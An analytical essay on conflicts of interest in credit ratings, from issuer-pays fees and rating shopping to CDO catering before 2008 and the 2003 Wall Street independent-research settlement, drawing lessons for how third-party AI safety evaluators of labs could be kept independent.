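John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909, and for about sixty years investors bought them in printed manuals. The business was small at first. Smith and Wright (2021), in *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis*, cite a 1974 report that put Moody's entire staff at no more than four people between 1920 and 1935. It was hard to make money from subscriptions because a rating is only a few letters long, so one subscriber could easily share it with many people who hadn't paid. Photocopiers made sharing even easier. Issuers had more to gain from a rating than any single investor did, and they probably became more willing to pay after 1970, when the railway company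 Penn Central went bankrupt and ended a long period in which few large American companies had defaulted.

Moody's began charging companies for ratings in October 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. These fees paid for expertise that subscriptions had never covered. By 1995 S&P employed 800 analysts and Moody's 560. Critics of this issuer-pays model need to explain who else would have paid those analysts.

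Regulators made ratings hard to do without. In 1936 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises American national banks, told banks to buy only bonds that "recognized rating manuals" listed as investment grade. Brokers must hold capital against possible losses on the securities they own. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, made the amount depend partly on the ratings of at least two "nationally recognized" agencies. The SEC named Moody's, S&P and Fitch as those agencies in March 1976. Rules for insurers and pension funds later referred to the same list.

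Smith and Wright found in the SEC's archives that some officials had argued against this and considered market prices a better guide than ratings. An SEC investigation had also shown that the Moody's division that rated short-term company debt kept Penn Central at "prime" until three weeks before the bankruptcy, although people there had known by 1969 that the railway might fail.

Such rules create captive demand, because an issuer needs a rating from a recognised agency even if investors think it is worthless. Smith and Wright describe a disagreement about how much this mattered. The law professor Frank Partnoy argues that the rules kept competitors out and let agencies keep their customers even as the quality of ratings collapsed. The economic historian Richard Sylla treats the SEC's choice as a minor detail and gives more weight to the value of the analysts' work. Both could be partly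 right, since captive customers can still get useful ratings. But captive demand removes one of the penalties for bad work. The Illinois audit law could have the same effect on AI evaluators from 2028 if labs choose their own auditors.

### Honest errors and a biased result

Ratings shopping can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies rate the same bond, and each rating equals the bond's true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The issuer sees all three ratings and publishes only the highest.

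The error in the published rating is then the largest of three random draws. Let φ be the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. Measured in units of σ, the average published error is:

3 ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)² dx = 6 ∫ φ(x)² Φ(x) dx = 3 ∫ φ(x)² dx = 3 / (2√π) ≈ 0.85

In the first integral, the 3 is there because any of the three agencies could be the highest, and Φ(x)² is the chance that the other two fall below x. Integration by parts gives the second expression. The third follows because φ² is symmetric about zero and Φ(x) and Φ(−x) average one half.

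The published rating is therefore too high by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, even though nobody lied. It is too high seven times out of eight, because it is too low only when all three agencies err downwards. The average bias is 0.56 standard deviations with two agencies and 1.16 with five.

Agencies that rely on the same data or models will tend to make the same mistakes, so their ratings vary less and the issuer has less to gain by shopping among them. If the correlation between any two agencies' errors is 0.5, the bias from shopping falls to 0.85 × √0.5, or about 0.60. This helps investors little, because they can't detect a mistake that all the agencies share by comparing ratings.

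An investor who knew that the issuer had consulted three agencies could subtract 0.85σ from the published rating to get an unbiased estimate, but someone who sees one rating cannot tell whether it was the only one. Making issuers publish two ratings helps, but an issuer can still consult three agencies and publish the two highest ratings. The highest of the three errors averages 0.85σ and the middle one averages zero, so the mean of the two published ratings would be about 0.42σ too high on average.

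In 2013, Europe began requiring two ratings for securities made from pools of loans. In *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025) studied 12,469 slices of such securities issued between 1998 and 2018. They still found signs of rating shopping after the reform, particularly where issuers had published fewer ratings, and noted that an issuer can withhold a third rating.

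Catering means an agency softens its own standards to win or keep a client. Shopping gives it a reason to do so. Suppose the agencies in the example earn a fee only when the issuer publishes their rating. If all three are honest, each earns the fee a third of the time. An agency that raises all its ratings by half a standard deviation, while its rivals stay honest, earns the fee about 48% of the time. The rivals lose business until they do the same. Once all three have raised their ratings by that amount, each again earns a third of the fees, and the published rating is 1.35σ too high.

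In this example, requiring issuers to publish every rating would stop shopping and remove the 0.85 standard deviations it added. The 0.5 standard deviations from catering would remain, because all three ratings include them.

### Standard and Poor's switch in 1974

For almost four years, Moody's charged issuers while S&P, the other of the two largest agencies, charged investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this period to test whether the source of payment affects ratings, by comparing the two agencies' grades for the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

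The economy and the bonds on sale also changed over this period, so comparing S&P's ratings before and after July 1974 would have proved little by itself. Moody's charged issuers throughout, and those other changes should have affected both agencies' grades. A change in the gap between their grades therefore points to something that happened at S&P.

Before the switch, S&P graded the bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards, its grades rose until the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. They estimate that this lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

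S&P raised its ratings only for bonds likely to bring it higher fees or bonds of lower credit quality, where a better rating was worth more to the issuer. This pattern is the best reason to blame the payment model. If S&P had decided that it had been too strict, it would probably have raised other ratings too.

The higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate, however. S&P may have been too harsh on weaker companies when it worked from public information, and issuers may have given it better information once they were paying. That could explain why the ratings of weaker bonds rose, but it doesn't explain well why ratings rose with the expected fee. The study is therefore good evidence that the source of payment influenced the ratings, though it can't show whether the old or new ratings were closer to the truth.

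An agency's owners can have a similar influence. Moody's charged issuers both before and after it went public in 2000, but Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, in *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, found that its ratings became significantly more favourable to issuers, relative to S&P's, after the listing. The change was larger for clients that posed a greater conflict of interest, and there was little evidence that the higher ratings predicted default any better. The conditions that AI evaluators published in September 2026 would stop labs from owning evaluators, but an evaluator could still acquire shareholders who want it to win more business from labs.

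### Competition for the same clients

Politicians and regulators often proposed more competition as a cure for bad ratings, reasoning that an agency with rivals would have to be accurate to survive. Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested this in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, using the growth of Fitch, which was much smaller than Moody's and S&P until a series of mergers. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

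Fitch's share grew much faster in some industries than in others. In real estate, its average share rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, while in one part of the transport sector it rose only from 12% to 15%. Becker and Milbourn could therefore test whether Moody's and S&P changed their ratings more where Fitch had become a serious rival.

Where Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. They also became worse at predicting default. When Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P graded speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it graded investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times when Fitch's share was high. Those two figures come from one version of the analysis, and the default tests use only S&P's ratings, but the other tests had results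 in the same direction.

Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had expanded in industries where default was hard to predict, which could explain the decline without competition. They tried to predict default from companies' accounts instead of their ratings. The accounts worked as well in the industries where Fitch was strong as elsewhere, so default doesn't seem to have been unusually hard to predict there. Fitch's growth was also unrelated to an industry's profits or its demand for debt. They also predicted Fitch's later share of each industry from its 1995 share alone, to exclude the influence of events after that year.

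These checks reduce the problem but don't remove it, because industries can differ in ways nobody has measured. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the question with the same measure of competition and tried again to control for whatever made Fitch grow faster in some industries. Becker and Milbourn's result is serious evidence, but the question is not settled.

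Shopping is an unlikely explanation for their result. Moody's and S&P rated more than 99.95% of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated, so issuers were not dropping them in favour of Fitch. Becker and Milbourn suggest instead that competition may have made a good reputation less valuable. An agency gives up income today to protect its reputation because it expects that reputation to bring profits later, and a new rival reduces those profits. The formula for the cost of candour gives another reason. A client that can easily replace an agency is more likely to leave after an unwelcome rating, so p₁ rises. Competition improves quality when customers who want accuracy choose the agency, but in this market the issuers chose it.

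### Mortgage securities before 2008

The best-known failure of the issuer-pays model involved collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a security backed by a pool of debts, often including mortgages or bonds backed by mortgages. The bank that assembles it sells it in slices called tranches. Investors in the top tranche are paid first, and those in the bottom tranche take the first losses. Much of the pool can therefore be rated AAA even if few of the debts in it are, provided that they don't all default together. The rating agency estimates how likely each debt is to default and how closely the defaults will be correlated, and these estimates determine how large the AAA tranche can be.

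Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, examined which of the two practices better explained the ratings of CDOs. They found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. If banks had merely shopped among honest agencies, the tranches with two ratings should have been safer, because they had satisfied two independent judges. Investors seemed to believe they were safer and accepted lower interest on them.

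The two agencies agreed closely on the grades. Of the money in tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96.3% was in tranches that both rated AAA. Griffin and colleagues found much less agreement in the assumptions behind the ratings of 716 CDOs. For the same deal, the agencies' estimates of the probability of default differed by 30.3% on average, and their estimates of correlation by 57.2%. When the researchers ran both sets of assumptions through a single model, the size of the AAA tranche differed by 10.5%.

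Although their assumptions differed so much, the agencies reached the same grades by departing from their own models. When Moody's assumptions allowed an AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P approved a tranche about 7% larger than its own model supported. When S&P was more lenient, Moody's adjusted upward by about 3.5%. The agencies did not discuss their assumptions with each other, but the bank dealt with both and could tell one what the other would accept.

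Larger adjustments predicted larger downgrades later. If the agencies had made them for good reasons, such as information that their models left out, the adjusted deals should have done well. The agency that had originally judged a deal riskier also tended to downgrade it further, so the analysts' first estimates had contained useful warnings that the final ratings hid.

Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the Moody's team that rated these deals, told the official inquiry into the crisis that the team had managed to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. He said the banker then brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings the deal needed. Before the 2010 reforms, a bank could also pay a small fee to break its contract with an agency and keep an unwelcome rating secret.

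Ratings shopping also played some part. In *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), Benmelech and Dlugosz found that securities with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if issuers had hidden worse ratings. But more than 80% of the tranches they studied had ratings from two or three agencies. They also blame statistical models that failed to allow for many borrowers defaulting at once in a recession. Even an independent agency would have made that mistake if it used the same models, so who paid the agencies cannot fully explain the crisis.

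### The case for issuer-pays

Mandel, an economist at the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that critics underrate how well the system works. Part of the evidence comes from mortgage-backed securities and CDOs that Moody's and S&P rated in 2006, just before the crisis. Mandel grouped the ratings into four levels and counted defaults over the next ten years.

| Rating in 2006 | Mortgage-backed securities in default by 2016 | CDOs in default by 2016 |
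|---|---|---|
| Prime | 22% | 19% |
| High grade | 46% | 26% |
| Medium grade | 68% | 40% |
| Below investment grade | 82% | 44% |

In both columns, securities with better ratings defaulted less often, so an investor who used the ratings to choose the safer of two securities would usually have chosen well. But about one in five of the securities in the top group defaulted, far too many for such a high rating. This mattered to a pension fund that could hold only highly rated bonds, because it relied on a high rating to mean that a bond was safe, not just safer than others. Similarly, an AI evaluator could correctly report that one model is safer than another while making both look safe enough to release.

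Mandel also expects reputation to discipline the agencies, because they know that every boom ends and that investigators will then go through their old decisions and internal emails. After the crisis the American government sued both large agencies. S&P settled for 1.375 billion dollars in 2015 and Moody's for almost 864 million in 2017. According to Mandel, neither case had enough evidence for a finding of fraud. Becker and Milbourn report that Moody's yearly revenue grew from 457 million dollars in 1997 to 2,259 million in 2007. Its settlement was about 38% of its 2007 revenue, paid ten years later, so a manager deciding in 2006 whether to refuse a deal had little reason to fear such a penalty.

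Public access is a better argument for issuer-pays. Everyone can see the ratings when issuers pay, including small investors, journalists and the economists who exposed the agencies' mistakes, whereas an agency paid by investors has to keep its ratings from non-subscribers. Issuer-pays loses this advantage when a rating is private. Companies that borrow from investment funds or insurers instead of selling bonds to the public often obtain ratings that only they and their lenders can see, so outsiders can't easily compare those ratings with other agencies' grades or with later defaults.

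The record of investor-paid agencies also supports the defence. In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) compared the corporate bond ratings of Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, with those of three issuer-paid agencies. Neither payment model was consistently stricter or more accurate. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and its accuracy was similar or worse.

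So the choice of agency mattered at least as much as the source of its income. Egan-Jones did change its ratings more often and make fewer sudden downgrades of several steps, but it also reversed itself more often. Investors who trade frequently may prefer that, while a regulator that bases capital requirements on ratings would probably prefer stable ones.

Comparing issuer-paid and investor-paid agencies in the same market can understate the benefits of the investor-pays model. Griffin and colleagues cite research by Xia in which S&P's ratings improved when it faced competition from Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency. If an investor-paid rival makes issuer-paid agencies more careful, the two groups' ratings will look alike even though the payment model matters, which would be an argument for having both. Other studies that Griffin and colleagues cite favour investor-paid ratings more clearly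 than Qin and Zhou's does, so the evidence is mixed.

Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that ratings shopping has led agencies to inflate ratings but argues that ending issuer-pays would not be enough to make ratings accurate. This is sensible, because removing the pressure to please a client doesn't give an agency better models or a reason to work harder.

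### When investors pay

Investors don't always want accurate ratings either. An investor who owns a bond benefits if its rating goes up, while one who has sold it short, betting that its price will fall, benefits if the rating goes down. Mandel adds that a fund about to buy a bond would like a cautious rating, because the issuer must then offer more interest, but once the fund owns the bond, it would prefer the agency to be slow to downgrade it.

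In *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, Tang, Peytcheva and Li tested whether clients' wishes influence ratings. Graduate business students played analysts at an agency that investors paid. Each student received the output of a credit rating model for two companies, one above investment grade and one below. Some learned that an important client owned the companies' securities, and others that the client had sold them short. The students gave higher ratings when the client stood to gain from a rise in the securities' price and lower ratings when it stood to gain from a fall.

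The bias was smaller when the students believed the company's other investors were sophisticated, probably because they expected closer scrutiny. Students with no career at stake can't show how large the effect would be in a real agency, where professionals have more experience and internal controls but also clients to lose.

There is some evidence that real analysts know what their clients want. In January 2013 the SEC sanctioned the rating agency Egan-Jones for false statements in its application for official recognition. Egan-Jones had said it did not know whether its subscribers held long or short positions in particular securities. The SEC found that the firm's staff knew some clients' positions, and that on at least three occasions the information reached Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst. The sanction did not establish that Egan changed a rating to suit a client.

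Users who pay for AI evaluations could also prefer particular results. A software company that has built its products on a model would lose money from a bad report, while an investor betting against the lab would welcome one. Relying on a group of subscribers with opposing interests would be safer than relying on a single large one. An evaluator can also separate the people who write reports from those who deal with subscribers, and keep the writers from seeing subscribers' investments and contracts.

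### What carries over to AI labs

Labs can shop for the most favorable evaluation. Suppose that 10% of a certain kind of attack succeed against a model, and that three honest evaluators each estimate this figure with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A lab that publishes only the lowest estimate will report about 7.5% on average. A lab can also shop without completing three full evaluations, by commissioning confidential pilots and abandoning those with unfavorable early results. A public register that recorded every engagement before it began would expose both practices. Each entry would need little more than the parties' names, the subject and the date, so it would reveal few secrets.

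Catering is harder to detect because AI evaluations rely heavily on judgement. If a lab mentions that another evaluator finished in two weeks or didn't count partial successes, the stricter evaluator may reasonably wonder whether it is being unfair. S&P and Moody's faced the same kind of comparison when rating CDOs. An evaluator can protect itself by settling on its method before the lab describes anyone else's, and by publishing its first estimate along with any later adjustment and the reason for it. Griffin and colleagues recommend similar disclosure for ratings.

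Becker and Milbourn's findings also give reason to doubt that a larger market in AI evaluation will raise standards. More evaluators would add skill and capacity, but if labs still choose their evaluators, they would also find it easier to replace a strict one. Embedding several organisations at once, as the evaluators' open letter proposes, is safer as long as all of them can publish and the lab can't drop one because of its findings.

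AI evaluation resembles the rating of CDOs more than the rating of ordinary company bonds. Thousands of companies issue bonds, and most matter little to an agency's income. CDOs came from a small number of banks, which repeatedly brought new ones to the agencies. Karimov and colleagues cite Frenkel's argument that having a few frequent clients weakened agencies' concern for their reputation with investors. There are even fewer frontier labs, and their products are at least as hard for outsiders to understand as CDOs.

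The comparison has other limits. An agency can rate a company from its public accounts without being invited, but an evaluator cannot test an unreleased model unless the lab grants access. The evidence on fees doesn't apply directly to evaluators such as METR that take no money from labs.

The largest difference between credit ratings and AI evaluations is that defaults eventually show which ratings were wrong. Becker and Milbourn call even this feedback slow and imprecise, because defaults are rare and may come years after the rating. AI evaluators get almost no such feedback on their estimates of catastrophic risk. If an evaluator judges that a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and no disaster follows, the estimate could have been right or far too low. Labs also replace their models within months, often before a dangerous weakness has had time to appear. An evaluator that caters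 to labs could therefore keep a good reputation for much longer than a rating agency that caters to issuers.

Some narrower claims do get tested quickly. Everyone can see the mistake if an evaluator reports that a model's safeguards resist a type of attack and amateurs defeat them a week after release, or if it concludes that a model cannot do a task and someone else gets the model to do it. Evaluators could make more of their work testable by adding dated forecasts to their reports, such as the chance that someone will publicly break a particular safeguard within 90 days. After a few dozen forecasts, readers could compare evaluators' records, and an evaluator that consistently made labs look safer than they were would have trouble hiding it.

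## When the industry pays but an outsider chooses: the 2003 research settlement

A public record of forecasts would expose a lenient evaluator only after labs had been choosing it for some time. The 2003 Wall Street settlement took the choice away from the payers at the start. It required ten banks to buy stock research for five years and had outsiders select that research. The arrangement ran its full term, so there is evidence about who read the research and what happened when the payments stopped.

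### What the banks had done

An investment bank earns large fees by helping companies sell shares and buy other companies. It also employs analysts who advise investors whether to buy, hold or sell shares, often in those same companies. A company dislikes a "sell" recommendation, so a bank that wants its business has a reason to discourage its analysts from issuing one.

*Securities Research* (2012), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, lists the ways in which regulators alleged that bankers influenced analysts in the late 1990s. Bankers helped to assess analysts' performance, and so influenced their pay, and had a say in which companies analysts covered. They also took analysts to sales presentations and implicitly promised favourable research to companies that hired the bank.

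The SEC accused all ten banks of failing to manage these conflicts and accused three of them of publishing fraudulent research. It also alleged that Henry Blodget, a well-known analyst at Merrill Lynch, had published views inconsistent with the negative ones he expressed privately. The defendants settled without admitting or denying the charges.

Outside researchers had been part of the problem too. According to the SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement*, five of the banks had made undisclosed payments for research. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do the Wall Street Settlements Sell Some Investors Short* (2003) describes documents showing that some banks had paid outside analysts for reports that looked objective but were meant to help sell shares. Requiring a second opinion would therefore have achieved little if each bank could choose who gave it.

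The court approved the settlement in October 2003. It totaled about 1.4 billion dollars, with 894 million in penalties and repaid profits, 80 million for investor education and 432.5 million for independent research. Two more banks settled on similar terms in 2004, which probably explains why some later accounts put the research money at 460 million. The original 432.5 million averaged 86.5 million a year over five years, but the banks' shares differed widely. WatersTechnology's *Settlement Firms Confirm Choices* reported that Piper Jaffray, one of the smaller banks, was to spend 7.5 million over the whole period.

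### How an outsider chose the research

Each bank accepted a set of obligations called Addendum A, whose third section covers independent research. The Bear Stearns copy, State of Maine's *Addendum A*, describes the procedure in detail.

Within 30 days of the court's judgment, the bank had to agree on an Independent Consultant with five authorities: the SEC's staff, the New York Stock Exchange, the brokers' self-regulatory body NASD, the president of the state regulators' association and New York's attorney general. The authorities also had to approve the consultant's fee arrangement. The consultant must not have had a significant financial relationship with the bank in the previous three years, and could not have any financial relationship with it for three years afterwards.

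The consultant then chose the research providers. The bank had a right to be consulted but could not overrule the consultant. The bank had to keep contracts with at least three providers at all times, though it did not need three to cover every company. No provider could do investment banking, or compete directly and significantly with the bank as a broker.

The consultant had to consider each qualified candidate's expertise, cost and past accuracy, including the accuracy of any reports already supplied under the settlement. The consultant also had to consider whether the candidate had enough other clients and income to be independent of the bank, how useful its research was to customers, and how much they used it.

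The bank had to deliver the independent reports to its American customers the same way it delivered its own research. It had to state on the first page of each of its own reports that free independent research was available. A broker who suggested a trade also had to tell the customer this, unless the customer was a large institution that had not asked for the notice. Trade confirmations and account statements had to show the independent ratings along with the bank's own.

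Under the settlement, a bank couldn't get rid of an unwelcome second opinion by ending its own coverage of a company, because the consultant had to try to keep buying research on that company for at least 18 months, or until the five years ran out. The bank also had to pay any liability the consultant incurred by acting in good faith, which gave the consultant less reason to avoid outspoken providers for fear of a lawsuit. Every year the consultant reported to the five authorities on the providers chosen, the research bought, its cost and the consultant's own fees and expenses.

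| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| How much each bank would spend | The settlement, before any research existed |
| Who would be the consultant | The five authorities and the bank, all of whom had to agree |
| Which providers to hire | The consultant, after consulting the bank |
| What the reports concluded | The providers |
| How prominently customers saw the reports | The bank, subject to minimum rules |

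The bank kept some influence because it could veto a consultant it expected to be difficult, and it controlled the website and the brokers through which customers received the reports. An AI version could let a lab object to a proposed consultant on listed grounds, such as a security risk or a tie to a competitor, and have someone else judge the objection. That would protect the lab's legitimate interests without letting it hold out for a lenient consultant.

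### A monitor the bank could not dismiss

The settlement also imposed rules on the banks' own analysts. Each bank had to hire and pay an Independent Monitor, approved by the regulators, to check that it was following those rules. The monitor's review began 18 months after the judgment, and the report was due within six months after that.

The bank could not dismiss the monitor without written approval from the SEC's staff, and it had to pay the monitor's usual rates, so it could not pressure the monitor by disputing the bill. The monitor could have no professional relationship with the bank for three years after the engagement, so it had no work there to lose during that time by writing a harsh report. But a monitor could still hope for work from other banks, and might not want a reputation on Wall Street for harshness.

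The bank had to adopt each of the monitor's recommendations unless it could show that the recommendation was unreasonable or suggest an alternative that would serve the same purpose. If the bank and the monitor could not agree, the SEC's staff decided. The bank could comment on a draft of the report and ask for commercial information to stay confidential, but it could not block the report. The report went to the regulators rather than the public, which protected the bank's secrets but meant that investors had to trust the regulators to read it properly.

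All the monitors concluded that their banks had effective procedures, and all recommended improvements. Their unanimous approval could mean that the banks complied or that the monitors were too lenient. Inspections by FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body that succeeded NASD in 2007, offer a partial check. According to GAO, FINRA and its predecessors inspected the settlement banks' compliance 36 times between 2005 and 2010 and found deficiencies eight times. Five of these concerned disclosure, such as a missing page reference. In the most serious case, a bank's electronic barrier between bankers and analysts failed for almost nine months. These results broadly support the monitors' conclusions, though the inspectors may also have missed major faults.

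### Independent, but not better

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, warned in 2003 that outside researchers would try to stay on good terms with the banks to get their contracts renewed. The consultant's authority removed most of that danger for the five years the duty lasted, because a bank could not drop a provider for criticising one of its clients. But the providers knew that afterwards each bank would decide for itself whether to keep buying their research.

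Suppose a provider hoped that a bank would keep paying it $1 million a year for three years after the duty ended. If a harsh report on an important client cut the chance of that from 30% to 20%, the report would cost the provider $300,000 in expected income (0.10 × $3 million). The bank could therefore influence the provider without any power over the current contract.

Some providers relied heavily on the settlement despite the criterion meant to prevent this. Time (2009) cited estimates of 60 to 70 providers and reported that dozens of small ones had come to depend on the money. At 86.5 million dollars a year, 65 providers would have earned an average of 1.3 million each, and the small ones presumably much less, because S&P, Morningstar and Argus were the largest suppliers. Depending on the whole scheme was less dangerous than depending on one bank would have been, because a provider that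 worked for several banks answered to several consultants, and no single bank could cut off all of its income.

The ban on investment banking did not cover every conflict. S&P could sell research under the settlement even though its separate ratings business collected fees from companies whose shares the research analysts judged. Similarly, an AI evaluator that sells advice to a lab's biggest customers could pass an independence test that excludes only lab funding.

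*Independent analyst research* (Buslepp, Casey and Huston, 2024) provides the best evidence on the quality of the research, comparing the reports that the settlement paid for with other reports by the same firms. This is fairer than comparing independent firms with banks, because it removes most differences in the firms' general ability. The settlement reports appeared to be of lower quality, and their quality declined in the later years, when the firms no longer expected the funding to continue.

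The formula for the cost of candour helps to explain that decline. An evaluator that stands to lose V has a reason to please whoever controls renewal, and if that person wants accuracy, it has a reason to work carefully. A provider earning 1 million dollars a year stood to lose 4 million if the consultant dropped it after the first year, 1 million after the fourth and nothing after the fifth. The consultant could therefore reward good research at the beginning but had little to offer near the end.

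The gap in quality could have arisen because the providers put less effort into reports that few people seemed to want, or because they had to cover companies outside their specialities, so it does not show that they favoured the banks' clients. Casey (2013), in *Do independent research analysts issue more or less informative recommendation revisions?*, examined independent analysts more generally and found their upgrades and downgrades significantly less informative than those of bank analysts. Bank analysts may have had conflicts of interest, but they also had more resources. Differences in resources, ability and workload accounted for part of the gap but not all of it.

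The settlement was good at protecting providers from the banks, but it gave them little reason to excel. An AI evaluation fund that copied it would need a selector who still had contracts to award after the first term, and a way to tell which evaluators had done careful work.

### Sixteen readers

Scott's July 2009 radio report, *Unbiased stock info may get scarcer*, cited a Wall Street Journal finding that only 16 retail investors had opened the independent reports on Credit Suisse's website in one year. Catherine Odelbo, who ran stock research at Morningstar, replied that the banks' brokers read the reports and passed them on to clients. Michael Mayhew, whose company tracks research firms, told Time much the same.

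Their explanation is plausible, since many customers of large brokerages rely on an adviser. But Morningstar was receiving settlement money, and neither Odelbo nor Mayhew said how many brokers used the reports or how many clients heard about them. Sixteen is the count from one bank in one year, which is too little to judge the whole programme by. Still, the number is so small that the scheme's defenders needed better evidence than they offered.

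Credit Suisse had also made the reports harder to find. FINRA fined the bank $275,000 after it failed to post 32,500 required reports between April and September 2007. For nearly three years it had also omitted some providers' research on 224 companies, although customers could still get another independent view on all but 45 of them. Even if the whole fine is attributed to the reports missing in 2007, it came to about $8.50 per report. A bank had little reason to spend much on promoting research that might contradict its own, and a fine that small added little incentive to do so.

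Some critics had expected small investors to ignore the reports, or to gain nothing by reading them. In *Enforcement Settlement with Wall Street Investment Firms* (May 2003), the Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, a group of independent experts, predicted that the fund would waste a great deal of money. The committee argued that individual investors do better by spreading their money across the market than by choosing shares, whoever advises them. If the committee was right, an investor who ignored an honest report on a single company lost little.

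Professional investors did not turn to independent firms in large numbers either. They vote on which researchers have helped them most and use the results to divide the trading commissions that pay for research. Independent firms' share of that vote peaked at close to 3% in 2006, according to figures from the consultancy Greenwich Associates reported by Opalesque. The figure covers all independent research, not just the reports bought under the settlement, but it suggests that the settlement created little new demand.

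Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general and the main force behind the settlement, believed that placing an independent report beside the bank's own would curb bias, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What's Wrong with Spitzer's Solution to Analyst Bias*. An analyst who expects a journalist or a lawyer to compare the two reports may be more careful, even if no customer does. Mayhew thought this had happened, but the banks' analysts came under new internal rules around the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to the independent reports.

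For AI evaluations, the easiest remedy is for the evaluator or a public body, rather than the lab, to host the full report at a permanent address. The lab can then link to it wherever it publishes its own safety results. The report should also reach someone who has to act on the findings. An insurer setting a premium or a regulator deciding on a licence has a much stronger reason to read a technical report than an ordinary user does.

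### When the duty ended

The duty to buy independent research expired for most of the banks in July 2009. Andrew Metrick, a finance professor, had doubted in 2003 that investors would pay enough to support many independent firms once the settlement money was gone, and he was largely right.

Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley Smith Barney said they would keep offering clients a second opinion. Other funding ended, and Time found that providers were already looking for different customers. Ross Smith Energy Group, a Canadian research firm, was moving into investment banking, which the settlement had barred its providers from doing. Argus and two other firms had joined the London Stock Exchange in a scheme to cover smaller companies that were willing to pay for it. Firms whose funding had been insulated from the companies they assessed were starting to take money from such companies.

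Posner's *Independent Analyst Research Fades* summarises a 2012 Reuters article in which Integrity Research, Mayhew's firm, expected spending on independent research to be 24% lower that year than in 2008. The end of the settlement was not the only cause, because banks and investment funds were also cutting costs after the financial crisis. The figure also includes research that the settlement never paid for. A fall of about a quarter still left most of the market in place, but the small firms that depended on retail research were in the most trouble.

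The duty had a fixed end and no successor, which probably did more harm than the size of the budget. If the regulators had invested the whole $432.5 million and spent 4% a year, the fund could have paid out about $17 million a year indefinitely. That is a fifth of what the banks spent a year, so it would have covered far fewer companies. But a smaller permanent fund would have avoided the final years, when providers had no renewal to work for, and it might have suited demand better. If a fund for AI evaluation has to be temporary, its replacement should at least be settled well before the final year.

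### Rules inside the banks

Independent research gave investors a second opinion. The settlement's other main reform changed the conditions in which the banks' own analysts worked, in an attempt to make their opinions more honest.

Bankers could no longer assess analysts, influence their pay or help decide which companies they covered. Senior managers outside investment banking set the research budget without reference to banking revenue. A significant part of a lead analyst's pay had to depend on the measured quality and accuracy of their research. Analysts could not help win banking business, and the research and banking departments had to work in physically separate spaces. With a few exceptions, the two departments could discuss a possible deal only through research managers or with legal or compliance staff present.

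A chaperone makes it harder for a banker to hint that a client would welcome a better rating. How well this works depends on whose interests the chaperone serves. At the banks, the chaperone was there to protect the analyst from pressure, whereas OpenAI's involvement when unlisted staff approach Apollo Research mainly protects the lab's information.

Two further rules made analysts' work easier to check. Every quarter the banks had to publish their analysts' past ratings, price targets and profit forecasts. A bank that stopped covering a company had to issue a final report explaining why, which prevented it from quietly dropping a company that deserved a bad rating. AI labs could adopt a similar rule for evaluations they end early.

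These rules left one conflict in place because analysts' pay could still depend on the whole bank's profits, much of which came from investment banking. Several people GAO interviewed pointed out that analysts knew a negative rating could reduce those profits and therefore their own pay. Some also noted that an analyst and a banker could simply talk somewhere else.

### What changed in analysts' recommendations

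GAO reviewed ten studies of analysts' work before and after the reforms. Most found less bias, but the findings were mixed on whether the research had become more useful. Some studies covered several questions and so count more than once here.

| Question | Studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did recommendations become less optimistic? | 6 | Five found that they did |
| Did banking ties have less influence? | 2 | Both found that they did |
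| Did recommendations fit analysts' own profit forecasts better? | 2 | Both found that they did |
| Did following the recommendations become more profitable? | 3 | One found a gain; two generally did not |
| Did recommendations become more informative to investors? | 4 | One found that they did; three found no change or a decline |
| Did profit forecasts improve? | 2 | One found less overestimation; one found that bank analysts became less accurate relative to others |

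The third question is a good test of honesty because it compares analysts' recommendations with their own forecasts. Analysts should be more likely to recommend buying a share if their forecasts imply that it is cheap. One study found that before the reforms of 2002 and 2003, they were less likely to recommend such shares. This negative relationship weakened after an earlier rule on how companies share information, and became positive after the reforms.

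Another study compared analysts whose banks had recently sold a company's shares with analysts who had no such tie. Before the reforms, analysts with a tie were more likely to recommend buying the shares. Afterwards that difference largely disappeared, but they remained less likely to say "hold" or "sell". AI evaluators could likewise stop exaggerating their praise but remain reluctant to criticise the labs they assess, and a reader who looked only for exaggerated praise would not notice.

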